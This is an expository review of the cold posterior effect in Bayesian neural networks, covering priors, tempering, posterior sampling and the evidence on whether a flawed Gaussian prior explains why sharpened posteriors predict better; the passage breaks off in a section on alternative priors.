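# What the cold posterior effect shows about Bayesian explanations of generalization in deep learning

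## Bayesian neural networks and the temperature of a posterior

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of those weights. A Bayesian neural network instead gives each of many settings a probability, based on how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it fits the training data. It then averages the predictions of all these settings, and probability theory determines how much each one counts. Yet Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that image and text classifiers predicted better when the most probable settings counted for more than the theory allows. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect.

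The effect matters outside Bayesian deep learning because several explanations of generalization (a trained network's ability to do well on examples it has not seen) use the same probability theory. If the theory predicts poorly when researchers apply it literally, those explanations may also be flawed, or they may rely on a part of the theory that the effect does not call into question.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

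Write θ for the full list of weights and D for a training set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability that the modeller gives to each setting of the weights before seeing data. The *likelihood*, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the observed labels; for independent examples it is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

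p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator, known as the marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It is the same for every θ, so the shape of the posterior depends only on prior times likelihood. For a new input x′ with unknown label y′, the prediction is the *posterior predictive*:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In words: run every possible network on x′ and average the predicted probabilities, counting each network in proportion to its posterior probability.

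This is closer to everyday practice than it looks. Take minus the logarithm of the posterior and drop the constant:

U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ)

For a classifier with a softmax output, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, the first term is the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss. If the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the second term, −log p(θ), equals the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², plus a constant. This is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Dividing U by n gives the average loss per example with a penalty coefficient of 1/(2σ²n), which is 0.00001 for σ² = 1 and 50,000 training images. Someone who trains a network with weight decay is therefore already looking for the peak of a Bayesian posterior.

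Hardly anyone can say what a particular weight in a neural network should be, so a prior over weights is hard to judge directly. The prior that matters is the *prior over functions*, which is the probability that the prior over weights, combined with the architecture, gives to each input-output function. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, illustrate this with the model f(x) = w₀ + w₁x. A Gaussian prior on the two weights gives a distribution over straight lines and assigns no probability to parabolas. In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights θ but none of the outputs. The weights enter the posterior predictive only through the outputs p(y | x, θ), so two priors over weights that induce the same prior over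 functions lead to identical predictions. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the map from weights to functions is hard to understand, which makes it hard to choose a sensible prior. A Gaussian prior over weights that seems harmless may carry strong, unintended assumptions about functions.

### Why the standard posterior should predict best

A distribution becomes sharper when it is raised to a power greater than one and rescaled so that its total is one again. This moves probability from unlikely settings to likely ones. Researchers write the power as 1/T and call T the *temperature*, a term from physics. T = 1 is standard Bayes, T below 1 is "cold", and T above 1 is "warm".

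No other temperature should beat T = 1 on average if the data come from the model's own prior and likelihood. Suppose we draw θ from the prior, then use the likelihood at that θ to generate a training set and one further example. A forecaster sees the training set and the new input, predicts a distribution q for the new label, and scores the logarithm of the probability q gave to the actual label. Given what the forecaster has seen, the label's distribution is, by the definition of conditioning, the posterior predictive at T = 1. The expected score is therefore a term that doesn't depend on q minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from this distribution to q, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. So no forecast, including one from a sharpened posterior, has a higher expected score than the T = 1 prediction.

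Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, checked this on toy data. He generated fifty-point datasets from a Gaussian process, a model that places a prior directly on functions, and made predictions with the same model at a range of temperatures. The predictions were best at T = 1 for both regression and classification.

The cold posterior effect is interesting because the argument that Bayesian inference is optimal depends on premises. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, stresses that the model must be perfectly specified. If some T well below 1 consistently performs better, then the prior does not describe the functions found in the real world, the likelihood does not describe how the labels arise, or the computation has not produced the intended posterior. Wenzel and colleagues list the same three possible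 causes.

### Cooling the whole posterior, or only the likelihood

Two different operations go by almost the same name. A *cold posterior* raises both prior and likelihood to the power 1/T. A *tempered likelihood* raises only the likelihood:

cold posterior: proportional to p(D | θ)^(1/T) × p(θ)^(1/T)

tempered likelihood: proportional to p(D | θ)^(1/T) × p(θ)

Researchers who sample from the posterior commonly use the cold version. The tempered version comes mostly from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, to the posterior by optimisation. Its users often reduce the penalty that keeps the fitted distribution near the prior, and Wenzel and colleagues show that this is the same as approximating a posterior with a tempered likelihood. Usage varies, however. Wilson and Izmailov, for instance, use "cold posterior" for the likelihood-only version, so two papers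 whose claims about cold posteriors seem to conflict may be about different distributions.

Raising a Gaussian prior of variance σ² to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives a Gaussian of variance Tσ². As Aitchison points out, a cold posterior with prior variance σ² is therefore exactly the same as a posterior with a tempered likelihood and prior variance Tσ². An experimenter who lowers T without changing σ² thus also tightens the prior. At T = 0.01, the prior's effective standard deviation is a tenth of its stated value. The equivalence depends on the prior being Gaussian, because raising a heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t to the power 1/T thins its tails as well as narrowing it.

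Suppose a model has one unknown number, θ, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and four observations average 1. For Gaussians, precisions (one divided by the variance) add. The prior and each of the four observations contribute 1, so the total precision is 5 and the posterior variance is 1/5, or 0.2. The posterior mean is the data average times the data's share of the precision, 1 × 4/5 = 0.8.

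| Posterior | Precision from prior | Precision from data | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes, T = 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tempered likelihood, T = 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

The cold posterior doubles the precision of both the prior and the likelihood, so its mean stays the same and its variance halves. Tempering only the likelihood has the same effect as counting each observation twice. The data gain weight relative to the unchanged prior, and the mean moves towards 1. If the prior variance in the last row were 0.5 instead of 1, the prior precision would be 2 and the row would match the one above it, in line with the rescaling rule.

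The same example shows that standard Bayes is optimal only on average over the prior. If θ is drawn from the prior, the standard posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.2 and the tempered mean 0.210, so standard Bayes does better. If θ is fixed at 2 and only the noise varies, the standard error becomes 0.32 and the tempered error 0.247. Tempering gives a lower expected error whenever θ is more than about 1.16 from zero, which happens in roughly a quarter of draws from this prior. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the common belief that T = 1 is always best for a well-specified model. A single dataset on which a slightly cold posterior does better is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a large gain that recurs across datasets and architectures is much harder to attribute to an unlucky draw.

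Temperature has little effect on the *predictions* here. A new observation carries noise of variance 1 on top of the uncertainty about θ, so the posterior predictive has variance 1.2 under standard Bayes and 1.1 under the cold posterior. More data would shrink the gap further. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that, at moderate sample sizes, tempering the likelihood has no meaningful effect on how sharp or how well calibrated the predictions are. The paper leaves open whether this result extends to neural networks. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a network usually has far more weights than its data can determine, so its posterior stays wide, leaving a lot of uncertainty that a lower temperature could remove.

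As T falls towards 0, a cold posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest U(θ), called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Ties aside, the prediction then comes from a single network, the one that minimises training loss plus weight decay. In the example, the mean stays at 0.8 while the variance goes to 0. If only the likelihood is tempered, the prior's share of the precision goes to 0, so the mean, 4/(4 + T), tends to 1, the average of the data. Cooling the whole posterior from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore gradually moves from full Bayesian averaging to something like the target of ordinary training.

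### Sampling from a posterior and scoring its predictions

Nobody can compute the posterior predictive integral for a network with millions of weights, so researchers draw a sample of weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions. Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each step it estimates the slope of U(θ) from a small batch of data, moves downhill, and adds random noise whose size depends on T. In its simplest form, with the noise switched off, this is exactly stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the usual way to train a network. The walk visits settings in the right proportions only if the steps are very small, and the batches add noise of their own. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion over the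 posterior surface for many small steps, using the full dataset at each one. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the finite step size. In the long run HMC samples the true posterior, but it needs a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised chips, and a single sample could take the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

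Sampling has since become less computationally demanding, at least for methods that skip the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training did. Their examples on image data use models with 11 million to 73 million weights. Their one example with a large language model involved sampling only 218 million of its 8 billion weights.

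Three scores recur in the experiments. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the most probable label is correct. Test log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and it is higher when the predictions are closer to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Two classifiers that give the correct label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 are equally accurate on that example, but their log scores are −0.51 and −0.11. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, since one that ignored its input and always reported the overall class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated. The best temperature can differ from one score to another, as Ng and colleagues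 observe, so the claim that a cold posterior predicts better is incomplete unless it specifies the score.

### Three claims that share the name "Bayesian"

One claim is that averaging over a posterior predicts well. Wilson and Izmailov give the usual argument for it, which is that many quite different weight settings of a modern network fit the training set but disagree about new inputs, so averaging over them should predict better than using just one. The claim concerns a procedure that researchers can choose to run, and the cold posterior effect bears directly on it.

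Another claim is that ordinary training resembles posterior sampling. Each run of SGD returns one network rather than an average over many. But if runs from many random starts arrived at each function with about its posterior probability, the posterior would describe what training tends to produce, even when nobody computes it. Arbel and colleagues review work that interprets SGD as approximate Bayesian inference in roughly this sense. The resemblance could hold or fail regardless of how well the posterior average predicts.

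The remaining, looser claim is that Bayesian quantities explain which solutions training finds and why those solutions generalize. The quantity might be the share of the prior that a function occupies, the marginal likelihood, or the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens, and a lower value means a simpler solution. This type of explanation can hold even if SGD does not sample faithfully from the posterior, as long as the quantity tracks which solutions SGD finds.

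How much the cold posterior effect affects the last two claims depends on its cause. If the cause is a flawed prior over functions, any explanation that relies on that prior has the same problem. If the cause is a likelihood that assumes noise the labels do not contain, the same explanation might need only a different noise level.

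## The 2020 finding that sharpened posteriors predict better

The debate began when Wenzel and colleagues, then at Google, tested a small image classifier and a small text classifier from the example code of Keras, a popular deep learning library. They sampled from each model's posterior at a range of temperatures and scored the averaged predictions on test data.

### Two standard classifiers, sampled at many temperatures

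The image model was a ResNet-20, a twenty-layer network with shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers. It sorted the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The training code augmented the images by flipping them left to right at random, padding them with a four-pixel border and cropping them back to size at a random position. The text model was a CNN-LSTM, which picks out short word patterns and then processes them in order. It labelled film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and no augmentation. In both models, every weight had an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, I).

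Wenzel and colleagues used SG-MCMC with momentum and took their step-size schedule from *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019). Each cycle starts with large steps, which let the sampler explore widely different weight settings, and ends with steps close to zero, which make the simulation accurate. They kept one weight setting from the end of each cycle. On CIFAR-10 they ran 1,500 passes through the training data, ignored the first 150, and averaged the predictions of the 27 networks from the remaining cycles.

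At T = 1 this average classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A single network trained with SGD reached 92.22%, so the Bayesian average made about 50% more errors. Accuracy and cross-entropy (the negative of the test log-likelihood, so lower is better) both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1 and stayed good down to T = 0.0001, where the average still beat the SGD network. On IMDB the T = 1 average scored 81.95%, again worse than SGD, and the best predictions came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

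An average of 27 networks sampled at T = 0.0001 beats a single network, even though a posterior that cold puts almost all its probability on the lowest-loss weights. This is probably because the large steps at the start of each cycle move the sampler to different low-loss regions, so the networks' predictions still differ. If so, the coldest runs resemble a collection of separately trained networks more than a sample from any one distribution.

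The comparison with SGD is less controlled than the comparison between temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the SGD network had a weight-decay coefficient of 0.002, roughly two hundred times what an N(0, I) prior implies. On IMDB, the SGD network used the same prior, but it overfitted after about ten passes through the training data. The team therefore reported its best test-set score from any point in training, which biases the comparison in SGD's favor. Neither problem affects the cold posterior effect itself, which concerns how performance changes with temperature.

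### Why a cold optimum troubled the field

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling also improved calibration and the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual label, even though cooling ought to make predictions overconfident. At T = 0.01, every training example counts a hundred times, as if the 50,000 photographs were five million independent ones. The repeats contain no new information, so a posterior built on them overstates what the data show.

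Much research in Bayesian deep learning aimed to approximate the T = 1 posterior more faithfully. If that posterior predicts worse than one ordinary network, a more faithful approximation might make the predictions worse. Statisticians already tempered posteriors when they distrusted a model, but Wenzel and colleagues point out that this mostly meant raising T above 1 rather than lowering it, so that the posterior would sharpen more slowly as data came in.

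In online reading notes on Wenzel and colleagues, Matt Graham doubts that "overcounting" the evidence is the right description of a cold posterior. With two classes, the likelihood of a label is an S-shaped function of the network's score in favour of that label. Raising this function to the power 1/T mostly shifts it sideways and barely changes its shape. The likelihood reaches half its maximum when the network gives the correct label a probability of 50% at T = 1, but about 99.3% at T = 0.01. A cold posterior therefore penalises networks that are only fairly sure of the training labels.

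Graham suspects that cooling mainly affected the prior, which narrows along with the likelihood, and would have liked to see a separate temperature for each. Wenzel and colleagues varied the width of the prior and found the cold posterior effect at every width they tried, so the narrowing is unlikely to fully explain it.

### Earlier papers had already used low temperatures

Wenzel and colleagues found that low temperatures were common in the literature, though few papers drew attention to them. Among researchers who used SG-MCMC, Li and colleagues in 2016 sampled at T = 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of a mistake in their code. Leimkuhler and colleagues in 2019 used temperatures below 0.001. Heek and Kalchbrenner in 2020 used T = 1/5 because they counted the data about five times over to allow for augmentation.

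The 2016 mistake recurred in later work by Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper. They describe a method that samples at T = 1, but their original code inadvertently lowered the temperature. In a revised version they report that tempering helps, that they took the temperature from the 2016 paper without tuning it, and that tuning could improve the results further. For 50,000 images that temperature is about 0.0045. Their best sampler had an error rate of 4.27% on CIFAR-10, against 5.17% for SGD with momentum. This was a success for averaging over a very cold posterior, although it looked like one for Bayesian averaging.

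Papers on variational inference did the same, multiplying the penalty for departing from the prior by a factor below 1. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2018) used factors of 1/2 and 1/10. Osawa and colleagues in 2019 used 1/5 and 1/10, again to allow for augmentation, and Ashukha and colleagues in 2020 used factors as low as 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at T = 1.

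This record makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one team's software. But the papers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some shared authors and settings, and researchers tend to keep whatever setting scores well. The record also gives an early hint about augmentation, since two of the teams had lowered the temperature specifically to account for it.

### Testing whether the sampler was at fault

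An inaccurate sampler could produce the same curves even if the T = 1 posterior predicted very well, so Wenzel and colleagues spent much of the paper testing their sampler.

The team used two temperature diagnostics to check the simulation. The sampler gives each weight a momentum, and in an exact simulation the momenta follow a known Gaussian distribution for any network. The team could therefore compute a "kinetic temperature" for each group of weights and check whether it fell inside the range that should contain 99% of such values. The second diagnostic, the configurational temperature, multiplies each weight by the slope of U(θ) with respect to that weight and averages the products over all weights. Its expected value is T.

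They ran the checks at T = 1 with and without the cyclical steps, and with and without preconditioning, which rescales the steps layer by layer:

| Sampler at T = 1 | CIFAR-10: kinetic temperatures in range | CIFAR-10: accuracy | IMDB: kinetic temperatures in range | IMDB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles and preconditioning | 98.9% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 82.0% |
| Cycles only | 97.7% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 51.3% |
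| Preconditioning only | 90.5% | 88.0% | 49% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 67.6% | 86.9% | 38.4% | 50.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the full sampler, used in the main experiments, had a configurational temperature of 0.94, close to the ideal value of 1. An error this small could not move the best temperature from 1 to below 0.1, so the diagnostics count against the idea that the sampler was simply running too hot.

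The IMDB results are less reassuring. Accuracy at T = 1 ranged from chance to 82% depending on the sampler, so a poor simulation alone can ruin the T = 1 prediction. Better diagnostics also didn't always mean better predictions. The sampler with only cycles had more temperatures in range than the one with only preconditioning, but its accuracy was barely above chance. Even the full sampler fell short of 99% on this task.

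Both diagnostics are also local, so a sampler can have the right temperatures even if it stays in one region of the posterior or visits several regions in the wrong proportions. *On Cyclical MCMC Sampling* (2024) shows that cyclical methods in general do not converge to the correct distribution. In a simple mixture of Gaussians with unequal variances, such a sampler gave the components the wrong weights. These methods do converge if the sampler moves between regions fast enough and the schedule is suitable, but nobody had established either condition for a ResNet-20.

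Wenzel and colleagues built a problem in which standard Bayes has to be best on average. They drew a small network from its prior, used it to label 100 random points, and then fitted networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units each. They sampled the posteriors with HMC and with their own method, which leaves out HMC's accept-or-reject step. Both methods predicted best at T = 1 and gave nearly identical predictions, so leaving out that step does not in itself create a cold posterior effect.

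It is doubtful how far this carries over to the original experiments, as Graham also remarks. The test networks had roughly 90 to 310 weights, while a ResNet-20 has more than 250,000. Even among these small networks, the divergence between the two methods' predictions grew about a hundredfold, from around 0.00001 with one hidden layer to around 0.001 with two or three. That is still very small, but we can't assume it would stay small with twenty layers. Both methods also used the full dataset at every step, so the test excluded the noise that small batches add. When Izmailov and colleagues later ran HMC on a ResNet-20, a sampler of the type that Wenzel and colleagues used chose the same label as HMC on about 91% of CIFAR-10 test images, whereas HMC chains agreed with each other on 94%.

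The error on the large networks was also hard to measure because the sampler's acceptance rate could not be used to gauge its accuracy. An accept-or-reject rule compares the probability of a move with the probability of retracing it. In *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients*, Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021) prove that the second probability is always zero for the update rule in Wenzel and colleagues' sampler. This update rule first changes the momentum and then moves the weights with the new momentum. Retracing the move would require the old and new momentum to be identical, which the random noise prevents. The acceptance rate is therefore zero however small the steps are.

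Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin then tried a related sampler without this defect on the same ResNet-20 with augmented CIFAR-10 images. Of the learning rates they tested, only 0.000001 gave an acceptance rate close to 1. They discarded the runs at 0.1, the rate at which Wenzel and colleagues started each cycle, as unstable. The comparison is loose because the update rules differ and Wenzel and colleagues collected their samples at the end of each cycle, when the steps were close to zero. Sommer and Rügamer also argue that when steps are small enough, the error from finite step sizes usually matters less than a bad starting point or too few samples. If they are right, a zero acceptance rate is a poor reason to reject the 2020 results, but the starting point and the number of samples still need to be checked.

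Noise from small batches acts like a higher temperature. If it were causing the poor predictions at T = 1, larger batches should shrink the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and the best temperature was below 1 every time, as it was for several batch sizes on IMDB. The smallest batches gave the best cross-entropy on both tasks. Batch noise is therefore an unlikely cause, though even the largest CIFAR-10 batch was far smaller than the full training set of 50,000 images.

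**Ensemble size.** At T = 1 the sampled networks differ more from one another than at low temperatures, so an average over 27 of them may be too rough. More samples would then cure the problem. The team estimated what infinitely many would achieve by fitting a curve to the cross-entropy C(S) of an average over S networks:

C(S) ≈ C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S²

For CIFAR-10 at T = 1, the fitted limit C(∞) was 0.341, compared with 0.358 for the average over the samples actually drawn. Longer sampling would have helped, but not enough to match the cold posteriors, and the result on IMDB was similar. The estimate assumes that further samples would resemble those already drawn, so it does not account for any region of the posterior that the sampler never reached.

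The last check tested the role of SGD's starting point. Networks trained with SGD start from carefully scaled random weights, which may steer them towards solutions that generalize well, and sampling might move them away from these solutions. The team trained a ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, switched to sampling for 500 passes, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its earlier accuracy and cross-entropy.

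Sampling had therefore done no lasting damage, but this result has two possible explanations. The walk may have stayed close to the original solution, so that SGD only had to return to it. Or it may have travelled far, and SGD found a good solution from the new position because it tends to reach such solutions wherever it starts. In the second case SGD has a helpful bias that posterior sampling lacks, and the experiment could not have detected it. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that their sampler was accurate enough and mainly suspected the prior.

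## The view that the prior over weights is at fault

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior N(0, I), which was a common choice in earlier papers. In a statistical model with few parameters, a carelessly chosen prior does little harm. The log-likelihood in U(θ) is a sum over n examples, while the log-prior enters only once, so a moderate amount of data outweighs it. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that this argument fails for neural networks, which often have at least as many weights as training examples.

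The ResNet-20 has more than 250,000 weights and is trained on only 50,000 images. The prior contributes half the sum of the squared weights to U(θ), which is above 125,000 for a typical draw from N(0, I). A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth on every image would have a total training loss of 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000. The two terms are similar in size, so the prior can still shape the posterior even with the full dataset.

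A prior can harm the Bayesian average without harming ordinary training. Training with weight decay looks for the peak of the posterior, whereas the average depends on where most of the probability lies, which in a space of 250,000 dimensions is far from the peak. The weight settings there are individually less probable but vastly more numerous, and the prior strongly influences which of them contribute to the average. If most of them compute bad functions, the average will predict poorly at T = 1, and cooling will help by moving probability back towards the peak.

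Wenzel and colleagues also had a precedent for a prior that looks harmless but has strong hidden effects. In 1995 Wolpert and Wolf proposed a model for estimating the frequencies of categories, but it took until 2002 for Nemenman and colleagues to show how much its prior assumed. Wenzel and colleagues feared that priors in neural networks had a similar problem, and expected it to get worse as networks grew.

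### What networks drawn from the prior compute

Wenzel and colleagues examined the prior by drawing weights for the ResNet-20 from N(0, I). They ran each network on the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged its predicted class probabilities over all the images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the image showed. Averaged over 100 networks, the predictions were close to uniform, so the prior does not favour any class overall. The problem is that a typical function drawn from it barely distinguishes one image from another.

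The team then tried He scaling, a common way to set starting weights, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs its unit receives. Networks drawn from this prior still favoured the same classes for every image, even when the prior also kept the bias terms (constants added to the signals) close to zero. In a sampling run with He-scaled weights, overall performance fell and the cold posterior effect remained.

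Wilson and Izmailov reply that such draws look worse than they are. When the prior variance of the weights is too large, the raw scores are large, and the softmax turns the gaps between them into near-certainty about one class. They reproduced the problem with N(0, 10·I) and then showed that draws from narrower priors gave predictions spread across the classes. One suitable standard deviation was 0.24, which matches a standard weight-decay setting. Even with the overly wide prior, conditioning on 10, 100 and then 1,000 images quickly corrected the scale of the scores in the posterior.

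They think the similarities that the prior assigns between images matter more, because these continue to affect predictions on very large datasets. They drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and compared its outputs on handwritten digits. At every prior variance they tried, outputs were more strongly correlated for digits of the same class than for digits of different classes. They also cite a 2016 result by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who raised a simple classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 71% by first passing the images through an untrained convolutional network. A Gaussian prior combined with a convolutional architecture evidently contains useful assumptions about images.

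Tuning the variance is a less convincing answer to the cold posterior effect itself. When Wenzel and colleagues used a small random network to label their synthetic data, weights with a standard deviation of 1 put almost every point in one class. A standard deviation of 0.05 spread the labels more evenly, but they hardly depended on the inputs. Predictions can therefore spread across the classes merely because the network doesn't strongly favor any class. The ResNet-20 runs showed the effect at every prior variance tested, from 0.001 to 10, a range that includes the value of about 0.06 suggested by Wilson and Izmailov. However, these runs used augmented images, so they don't show whether the variance would matter without augmentation.

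Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, measured how the width of a Gaussian prior affects a ResNet-20's confidence on CIFAR-10 before and after training. Networks drawn from the prior became more confident as the prior widened. After training, the width made almost no difference to confidence. Every posterior at T = 1 had low confidence, while a cold posterior could reach 99% even when draws from its prior had a confidence near 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

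Normalization layers probably explain part of this. They rescale the signals inside a ResNet-20, so multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged. A wider prior therefore mostly just enlarges the final scores. Whatever the reason, the result weakens the evidence from prior draws, because their overconfidence is a poor guide to the posterior. It also weakens the case for Wilson and Izmailov's remedy, since a variance that makes the draws look sensible need not change the posterior much. Marek and colleagues went on to build priors that act on the predictions and push them towards confidence.

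Izmailov and colleagues found a similar insensitivity when they sampled with HMC and without data augmentation. They ran one short chain of 40 samples for each prior variance on CIFAR-10 and IMDB. Very narrow priors hurt performance, but a wide range of variances worked about equally well, and all of them beat SGD. They suggest that under a wide prior nearly every sampled network is overconfident, but the networks are confident about different labels, so their average can still be well calibrated. On some test images, the true label's probability did switch between near 1 and near 0 along the chain. The averaged predictions should have been poor if wide Gaussian priors led mainly to useless functions.

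The evidence on network size is more favourable to the bad-prior view. Wenzel and colleagues sampled fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth at a width of 128 units, then the width at a depth of three layers. The best temperature was lower for larger networks, as one would expect if the prior's influence grows with the number of weights. But a larger network's posterior is also harder to sample accurately, and it is wider, so temperature has more effect whatever the original fault.

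### Does a stronger effect on small datasets implicate the prior?

Because the log-prior enters U(θ) only once, shrinking the dataset raises the prior's relative influence. Wenzel and colleagues shrank the dataset and compared the T = 1 Bayesian average with the single network that minimises the same U(θ). On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the average still performed well, while the single network's cross-entropy got much worse. On IMDB, the average deteriorated faster than the single network. They called the results inconclusive but thought the prior was somewhat implicated.

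Noci and colleagues refined the test by varying the temperature at each dataset size. They argued that a bad prior should produce a stronger cold posterior effect when the dataset is small. They used a ResNet-20 with a N(0, 1) prior on each weight and no augmentation, and took their images from SVHN, which has about 73,000 training photographs of house-number digits. On the full dataset, T = 1 was close to optimal. They then drew random subsets ranging from 32,768 images down to 4,096, kept the number of sampling steps the same, and compared the cross-entropy at the best temperature with that at T = 1. The smaller the subset, the more cooling helped. The results were almost identical when they used fewer steps on smaller subsets.

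They found the same pattern with a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and with the text model on IMDB. But the ResNet-20 showed almost no effect on CIFAR-10, even on small subsets. A simple version of the bad-prior view has trouble explaining this exception, because the architecture and the prior were the same as on SVHN. N(0, 1) may suit photographs of objects better than photographs of digits, but then the prior is not bad in general, and nobody has an independent measure of which datasets it should suit.

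Noci and colleagues' toy problem isolates the prior better. They drew points from two round Gaussian clusters in the plane, each with variance 1, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The best possible boundary is the straight line y = −x. They sampled a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, using all the data at every step. The effect was again stronger with fewer data points. With 32 points, the boundary at T = 0.01 was simpler than the one at T = 1.

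In this problem the likelihood can be exactly right, because some setting of the weights describes the label noise correctly. The log odds between the clusters are 2(x + y), a linear function that the network can represent, and the clusters overlap enough that even the best boundary misclassifies about 8% of points. The remaining explanation is that this function is an unusual draw from the prior. Noci and colleagues suggest that standard Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions, and that the statisticians who found warm posteriors helpful were using priors that favoured simple models. However, cooling also tightens the prior, and smaller weights by themselves tend to give smoother functions, so a narrower Gaussian might have simplified the boundary without any cooling.

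For real datasets, it is less safe to infer a bad prior from a cold posterior effect that is stronger at small n. The table compares two cases of the earlier example with one unknown number θ, in which the prior and the assumed noise both have variance 1. In the first case, the prior is misleading because θ is 2. In the second, the prior is exactly right but the true noise variance is 0.5, so the data are cleaner than the model assumes. The table gives the expected squared error of the posterior mean, averaged in the second case over θ drawn from the prior.

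| What is wrong | Observations | Error at T = 1 | Error with tempered likelihood, T = 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (θ is 2) | 4 | 0.320 | 0.247 | 23% |
| Prior (θ is 2) | 40 | 0.0262 | 0.0250 | 5% |
| Noise level (0.5, not 1) | 4 | 0.120 | 0.111 | 7% |
| Noise level (0.5, not 1) | 40 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 | 1% |

The benefit of tempering shrinks with more data in both cases, because the posterior narrows and its temperature matters less. The best temperature does not distinguish the two faults either, since it does not depend on n in either case. It is 0.25 when θ is 2 and 0.5 when the noise level is wrong. A neural network is far more complicated than this, but an effect that grows as the dataset shrinks could come from a bad likelihood as well as a bad prior.

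*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) describes a property of the standard likelihood that could produce this result. If all possible class probabilities for an image are equally plausible beforehand, the expected probability of the labelled class after one label is only 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes that is 18%. On a large dataset, labels on similar images can reinforce one another, but on a small one the model may stay unsure even about correct labels. Cooling would then help most on small datasets even with a reasonable prior. Noci and colleagues' ResNet-20 also used batch normalization, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, so its likelihood differed from the standard one, which treats each image separately.

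### Replacing the Gaussian

If the Gaussian is the problem, a better prior should improve predictions at T = 1 and remove the need for cooling. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for one in the weights of ordinary networks trained with SGD and no weight decay. In fully connected networks, the weights were heavy-tailed, meaning very large values were more common than under a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar. In a ResNet-20, these correlations appeared in every layer and were strongest in the later ones, while only the early layers were somewhat heavy-tailed.

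The team built three priors from these observations. Two were heavy-tailed, the Laplace and Student's t, and the third was a Gaussian with correlations between nearby weights in a filter. They took the general shape of each prior from the trained weights but did not fit its settings to them. They ran five SG-MCMC chains for each combination of prior, model, dataset and temperature.

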